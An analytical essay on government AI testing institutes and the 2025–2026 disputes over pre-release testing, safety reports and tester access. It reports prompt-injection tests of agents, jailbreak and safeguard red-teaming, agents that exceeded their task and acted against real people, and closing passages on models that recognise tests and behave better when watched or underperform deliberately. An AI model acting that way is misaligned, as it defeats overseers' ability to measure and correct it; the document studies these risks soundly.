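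| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are small. The British institute had 14 apprentice tasks in the Sonnet test, so 36% against 29% is a difference of one task. On the American challenges, 32.5% against 35% is also a difference of one task, out of 40. The upgraded Sonnet's score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46% a month later, in December, when there were 13 tasks. On the machine-learning test, either the institute left the upgraded Sonnet out of the December comparison or the model's score had fallen by at least eight points. The testers said that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error and that they had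 tuned their agents for particular models.

In the American institute's hacking tests, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. This is stronger evidence of o1's lead than its score of 45%, which has a standard error of 8 points and so a range that overlaps with that of the best comparison models. On the British tasks, o1 did worse than the upgraded Sonnet. A company that had worked with only one of the institutes could therefore have received either a mild warning or mild reassurance, depending on which one it was.

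The developers released each model before users could read the government testers' findings. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentioned the tests but did not include the results. It introduced them with the words "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts", which Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* had already used to introduce the Sonnet test. The identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI may have copied it from Anthropic, or the institutes may have suggested it to both companies.

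### What later tests added

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the British hacking tasks were at beginner or apprentice level, and none required the skills of state hackers. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

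This progress exposes a weakness in comparing a new model with the best ones already available. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with its comparison models, which a company could reasonably have found reassuring. But if each model is only slightly better than the last, every test can give the same reassuring result while the ability grows fivefold in two years. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as an expert's skills or what an attacker could do without AI, would reveal the growth.

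UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can finish alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models it tested after that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. Mythos Preview improved significantly on earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

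More capable models also made testing riskier. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task in a hacking test and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

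### New names, and a narrower list

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle called this the logical next step but promised that the institute's work "won't change".

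Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias and that the public expected a body like the institute to deal with security. He had told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published that December, still lists autonomous behaviour and influence on humans among the subjects of the institute's tests.

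The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

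| Subject | Britain's institute after February 2025 | The American centre after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Safeguards against misuse | Kept | Kept in practice |
| Models acting beyond human control | Kept | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Not named |
| Criminal misuse | New team | Not named |
| Foreign models | Models from any country | New priority, with a focus on adversaries |

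Writing in July, Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describes it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao is right about the purpose the government gave the centre, and the word "demonstrable" probably discourages the study of dangers nobody has yet observed. MacKenzie is closer to the truth about the tests, since the renaming took little out of the two institutes' shared programme. Neither of their joint reports in 2024 had covered bias.

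### From measuring to repairing

In 2025 the government testers spent more time looking for specific weaknesses that the companies could fix. On 12 September both companies published accounts of this work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and attacked it after its release in July. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session under some circumstances. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

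In May, UK AISI began testing the protections meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and, in August, GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes and asked it to try again. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the protections were much stronger, and only sophisticated attacks that set off many alarms still got past all of them.

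Anthropic described a similar arrangement in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested successive versions of its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect attempts to get round the safeguards, including before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to all, and let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked. One discovery led Anthropic to rebuild part of its defences, because a patch would have left similar weaknesses open.

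This is far deeper access than the British testers seem to have had in June 2024, and it is hard to explain as superficial inspection for publicity. However, the companies chose which findings to describe, and all of those reflect well on them. The institutes endorsed the accounts in UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but neither listed weaknesses that the companies had left open. The companies also got expert help securing products they were selling, which gives them a commercial reason to welcome government testers, especially for a product such as ChatGPT Agent, whose flaws would harm customers. This commercial reason explains the months of work on biological weapons less well.

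### The testers as a profession

By the end of 2024 the government testers shared many methods, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a profession. The American institute adapted its 40 hacking challenges, collected by Stanford researchers, to run on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. It also used the British institute's classification to describe the skills the challenges required. The two reports describe the agents, the ten attempts and the margins of error in nearly the same words. Safety nonprofits in several countries have also adopted the British tools, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

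People moved between the labs and the institutes, as Paul Christiano had done. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with drawing top technical staff into government even though it pays less than the companies. Politics in Washington limited this movement. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as director of CAISI after four days in 2026.

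The testers agree mainly on how to test. They think a tester should draw out a model's best performance, give it tools, report the uncertainty and tell the developer about problems before the release. In their 2024 reports, they had no agreed view on how bad a result must be before a company should hold a model back, and they used disclaimers to exclude that question from their task. Whether the tests were long or deep enough was also open to dispute. The institutes could tell a company that its safeguards had failed, but unlike Johnstone's treaty lawyers, they had no common text to interpret when judging whether a release was wrong.

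The agreements also remained in place after the change of government, although NIST had presented them as building on the executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Both institutes had tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 by the time Anthropic released it in May, two weeks before Lutnick renamed the American institute. No American law required the tests then, and the American institute's future was uncertain. The tests are some of the best evidence that government testing had become routine for Anthropic, though the British government still wanted it to continue.

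After June the American government again asked for tests, for its own reasons. In September NIST credited Trump's AI Action Plan for the joint work, but acknowledged that CAISI had been helping developers for a year. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers. It also reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the new government's instructions and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently gave CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed. In a review of its year, UK AISI wrote that it had tested more than 30 models and believed developers kept working with it because its tests were rigorous and reproducible.

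A government could still change the arrangement despite routine and professional respect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In 2026 the US government temporarily asked American developers not to give UK AISI unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump" and calls for it to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. CAISI's legal status was still being negotiated in June 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill to establish it by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

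## Testing institutes beyond Britain and America, 2024–2026

Other governments soon founded institutes with much the same name and purpose as the British and American ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. They probably mistook the total membership of the international network that these bodies formed in November 2024 for the number of other countries. The network's ten members include Britain and the United States, which leaves eight others, one of them the European Union.

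*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each institute did in the network's three published joint tests. The last column of the table uses these records.

| Member | Institute | Main work | Joint tests in which it ran models, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Guides for companies, standards | 1 |
| Singapore | A university centre, designated in 2024 | Testing tools, joint tests | 3 |
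| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | Carrying out the AI Act | 1 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Research and evaluation | 1 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Research | 0 |
| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Coordinating existing state laboratories | 1 |
| Australia | The national research agency at first, then an institute of its own | Research and evaluation | 2 |
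| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Local languages, fraud tasks | 0 |

Most of these bodies are small. Canada gave its institute C$50 million for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The EU office had about 60 people in early 2025, according to Japan AISI (2025), and they worked on AI promotion and legislation as well as safety. Britain's institute had more than 200. Only the EU office works under a law that lets officials demand access to a model.

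None of the eight appears to have published a test that it ran on a frontier model before the model's release. Some have agreements with developers, but these contain weaker commitments than the British and American ones. Under the memorandum that Anthropic signed in Tokyo in October 2025, the company and Japan AISI exchange information on methods "for companies to evaluate" their models, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). Australia's 2026 agreement with Anthropic goes further by including joint safety evaluations. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) says it mirrors the company's arrangements with the United States, Britain and Japan, but this makes the Japanese agreement sound stronger than its published summary does.

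### The network and its first test

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four aims: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualified each aim with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members did not promise one another access to unreleased models, which belonged to companies.

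Canada and South Korea founded their institutes in November 2024, the month the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched, and France created INESIA two months later. A government that wanted to join the network had a reason to found an institute, whether or not it had a model to test.

In the weeks before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The testers knew the first two were probably too easy for current models but used them to compare their testing methods.

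On the mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, the British at 94.8% and the Americans at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7% and the British at 73.3%, largely because the Americans had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. That gap is larger than six of the ten gaps between rival models that the British and American institutes reported that winter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

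### Languages and agents

The second test, in February 2025, dealt mainly with language. Singapore's institute put up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. (Vij and colleagues put both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but Mistral Large has 123 billion, so either the size or the name is wrong.)

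Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked its grades. They disagreed with it more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

In a separate part of the exercise, British testers ran Mistral Large on 40 public hacking tasks and a set of cybersecurity questions that France had contributed. Japan and South Korea translated the material to see whether the model's skill changed with the language (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

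The third and largest test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. In the part led by Singapore, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages with simulated tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. An agent passed a task if it refused the crime, or did the harmless job without obeying the hidden instructions.

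One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) see this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, though they warn that the tests of agents and chatbots used different models and tasks. The pass rate also combines unsafe behaviour with incompetence, because on some harmless tasks an agent failed if it could not use its tools. Such tool failures occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation.

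Britain led the other part of the test, on hacking, with Australia and the EU AI Office. They varied one setting at a time on two open models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*).

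### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over what to test and how to score it from control over the computers and model access needed to run the test. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew between the second exercise and the third, when its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

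There is no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. Canadian staff translated and graded answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped analyse the hacking results. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or had no alternative. They also relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

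There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because it keeps ten governments from running the same public model on the same questions and brings in people who know languages such as Kiswahili. Native speakers found errors in the automated grading that the leading institutes would otherwise have missed. In the third test, automated grades differed from human grades most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This supports including small institutes, but it also supports Adan and colleagues' complaint, since Kenya had no control over the grading system and India was not a member.

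These exercises tested methods, and none could have delayed a release. The first two used models that were already public, and the third appears to have as well. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test published by October 2026. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, made Britain its coordinator and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a long-term focus on measurement.

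Since then, the network has mostly written guidance. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first joint guide, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping usable records. Canada's institute argued separately for publishing almost everything about a test except details that would help an attacker or spoil the questions. The French advised testers with little time or computing power to ask first which decision a result could change (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). If developers and private testers follow this advice, it could affect more tests than another institute with its own access would, but the guide is new and it is too early to tell.

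### Japan copies Britain

Japan's Cabinet Office was unusually frank about the weaknesses of the country's AI safety institute in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the institute. It counted 31 staff, including people on loan from other bodies. It concluded that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, did not look for hidden backdoors in models, and in practice produced only guides for companies. The institute had released other organisations' work under its own name, including a safety dataset from a national research institute and an automated testing tool built by contractors such as the electronics company NEC. A week before the plan, Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) had listed what is probably the same tool among the institute's achievements.

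The institute had the name and the international seat without the central activity, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. But decoupled organisations avoid collecting evidence of their own shortcomings, while the Cabinet Office published evidence of the institute's shortcomings to get more money and people. The government had set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget, compared with ¥380 million the year before.

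Japan's plan is also the clearest case of imitation among these governments. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling party urged the government to use Britain's institute as the benchmark for Japan's, and to make Japan's one that developers worldwide would commission to test models before release. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain", but the Cabinet Office's timetable is for 60 people within a year and 100 within about three years.

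Japan's Cabinet Office sorted other governments into three groups and proposed to take the best from each. Britain and the United States build testing expertise inside government, the EU and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source tools and researchers. The grouping understates Singapore's testing work, since only Singapore and Britain ran models in every joint test. Under Japan's plan, government and industry would write benchmarks together, and the institute would use them to test models.

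An institute's name is poor evidence that it copies Britain or the United States. Both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but Japan and Canada kept it, and Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute that November. Japan has followed the two countries more closely in substance, since its plan adds tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It may have copied Britain because it fears the same attacks. But Japan set up its institute before it was able to test models. The institute opened in February 2024 and still could not test one two years later.

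### China's tests

China's legal duty to test before release predates all of these institutes. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must assess the security of any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and file the service with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt systems not offered to the Chinese public.

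China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in TC260-003, a technical document issued in February 2024. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The first group of risks concerns political content, such as calls to subvert state power or harm national unity. The others include discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights and inaccuracy. The committee also told developers to pay attention to self-replication, deception and help with weapons, but set no test for them.

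The Chinese test differs from British and American hacking tests in scoring as well as subject matter. It measures a model's average behaviour, while the British and American tests allow ten attempts per task and count a single success as evidence that the model can do it. A model that gives an unacceptable answer one time in ten, independently each time, would pass the Chinese test. Someone who asked it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so British and American testers would usually record that the model could do it. The Chinese method suits a regulator who wants to know what ordinary users will see, but it gives little information about what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

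In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and be open about what their systems can do. The text resembles the Seoul commitments but does not include a promise to publish thresholds beyond which a company would withhold a model, so the signatories committed to less.

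The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, is the nearest Chinese equivalent of a national institute. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly represents China in discussions abroad. China is not a member of the international network, and in July 2025 it proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. That month the Shanghai laboratory published tests of models that were already available to the public, covering hacking, biological knowledge, deception and self-replication, as Western institutes and developers do.

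## The dispute over what counts as adequate testing, 2025–2026

By early 2025 the leading developers had promised twice, at the White House and in Seoul, to test their most powerful models and report on them. Neither commitment defined a release, set a deadline for reports or specified how long testers should have. After several launches that year, companies had to explain how they interpreted their promises, and each gave a different answer.

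### What counts as a release

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback, and that the card would come with the production version. TIME pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

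The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model, when Google began calling the model a "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager" (Kahn and Nolan 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had not finished its tests, or was holding back the results until all its users had the model. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it published a 17-page version, which reported significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking.

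Sixty-three British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* in August 2025. PauseAI UK campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments and rejected the "experimental" label. They wrote that once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

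Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). However, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after the model's release on 25 March, though most readers would take its reply to mean that the institute had tested the model before then.

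The Seoul text supports Google on some points. Companies promised to assess risks "before deploying" a model and to consider outside results "as appropriate". If Google had finished its own tests by 25 March, it had met that promise under any definition of deployment. The companies also promised public transparency but set no date for it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* in effect concedes this by accusing Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the paragraph on assessment.

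PauseAI's other charge is stronger. In the eighth paragraph, the signatories promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess their models. In April Google would not tell reporters whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longer card mentioned only unnamed external testers. Google could have argued that the paragraph calls for a general description, not a list for each model. By late August it had named AISI and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which gave the critics most of the explanation they had asked for.

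The dispute over the card drew attention away from a bigger change. The British institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its release, but it got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model was public.

### Models at work before any release

Developers can also use a model internally months before customers see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Other researchers use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues chose the wider definition because a model sold to the public as a chatbot may also work in the company's training systems, and testing the chatbot would reveal little about what the model does there.

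A faulty or compromised model used inside a company before release could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. A test timed for the public launch would come too late to prevent this. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development.

The signatories at Seoul agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They did not define deployment, so a company can treat internal use as part of development. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about internal use. From the details, rivals could learn that a new model is coming, and attackers could learn how the company monitors its systems. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push competitors to do the same.

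Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a short summary and giving the details to auditors and regulators in confidence. They suggest reporting benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that a company can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it learns. California's law and the EU's code of practice already ask for some information on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues complain that neither specifies what companies should disclose.

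Some developers have begun to accept outside scrutiny of the AI systems they use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review held before staff start using a model.

### Which models need testing

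OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, and declined to publish a card for it. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Those two models came out two days after GPT-4.1, but OpenAI could probably have made the same argument on launch day because o1 had been on sale since December.

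OpenAI's reading fits the documents it had signed. The White House pledge of July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful" than the industry's frontier. At Seoul, the UK government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If these definitions refer to overall ability, a model weaker than its developer's best falls outside both.

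However, the Seoul definition doesn't include the word "overall". GPT-4.1 was strongest at programming, where it beat some of OpenAI's existing models. If the definition is read as comparing models one ability at a time, a model that matched the leaders at writing code would be covered even if it lagged in mathematics. This reading makes more sense for safety, but OpenAI wasn't obliged to adopt it.

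Critics also pointed out that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had tested and found to be below its danger thresholds. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell how close the newer model came to those thresholds. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini provides a partial answer. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model had reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. If o3 was better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task, then GPT-4.1 was below the thresholds too. But this inference does not cover GPT-4.1's safeguards.

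OpenAI may have run tests even though it refused to publish a report. But its interpretation of its obligations would excuse it from both testing and publishing a report. Like the rising threshold in the July 2023 pledge, that interpretation would exempt increasingly capable models each year.

### What companies must publish

Google and OpenAI gave reasons for withholding a card, but xAI initially gave none. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul text, in which companies said they would publicly report what their models can do and where they fall short. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no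 results.

| Model (2025) | Released | First safety report | Reason given for the delay or absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February | 22 days later | OpenAI said only that it had tested rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 22 days later | An "experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Dated 42 days later | None |

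xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, though TIME was still reporting at the end of that month that xAI had not released one. The results would have interested outsiders on launch day. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 answered 60% of the questions correctly through xAI's interface for developers and 71% in the consumer version. Human experts score 22.1%. On finding mistakes in biological protocols, the model scored 47% against the experts' 38.4%. With the safeguards removed, it also solved 43% of 40 public hacking challenges.

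xAI still judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. It cited the model's refusals, which left almost no harmful requests answered, and filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It did not test nuclear or radiological knowledge, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and control the materials. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but a test would have shown whether restricted information had reached the model anyway.

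Microsoft, which offered Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran separate tests and found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak benchmarks. xAI had reported that jailbreaks got the model to answer no more than about 1% of harmful requests. The two companies used different tests, so both findings may be correct, but a buyer who read only xAI's model card would have had much more confidence in the model.

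The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. xAI did not invoke that exception, and it showed in August that it could describe its results without giving attackers much help. Its card described the protections in place "as of this writing", so readers could not tell which of them had been working on 9 July. Publishing a report does not make a model safer, but for six weeks the public could not know that a widely available chatbot outscored virologists, or what protections it had against misuse of that skill.

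xAI's reporting then became more regular. xAI (2025) issued a card for Grok 4.1 dated 17 November, the day it released the model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a change log that lists corrected scores five days after the first version. Criticism may have helped, but the law was also closing in. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Grok 4 card that followed mentions customers in the EU. In a framework dated 30 December, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with California's new law.

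### How much time and access testers need

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time with its newest models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation saves time on question sets, which a computer can run overnight, but it saves much less when testers have to build an agent, find out why it fails and try again, or when skilled people look for ways past the safeguards. The British testers who ran out of time to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability were doing this slower kind of work.

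A short test can also produce a reassuring result because it ended early. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If he had stopped after three days, Anthropic might have published a shorter list of weaknesses, and outsiders would probably have read that as good news.

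METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much terms of access can vary, even between the same tester and company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. The following spring, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the second.

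In the autumn of 2026 METR published two reviews of different sections of Anthropic's August report, on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Two weeks later METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic also provided extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact its confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

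Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing that six METR staff had almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This answers the complaint that outsiders see too little, but evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to share their assumptions, and the company can end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

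### Tests that a model can recognise

More testing time helps less if the model behaves better in tests than it would elsewhere. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on each task. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and running 3,000 tasks raises the chance to 95%. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, the tester needs about 30,000 tasks for the same 95% chance. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tasks will reveal the misbehaviour.

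When a model knows it is being tested, the tests most undermined are those of how it chooses to behave. Tests of ability are affected only if the model deliberately performs badly, which is a stronger assumption. A model that does its best on a hacking challenge still shows what it can do, even if it knows the challenge is artificial.

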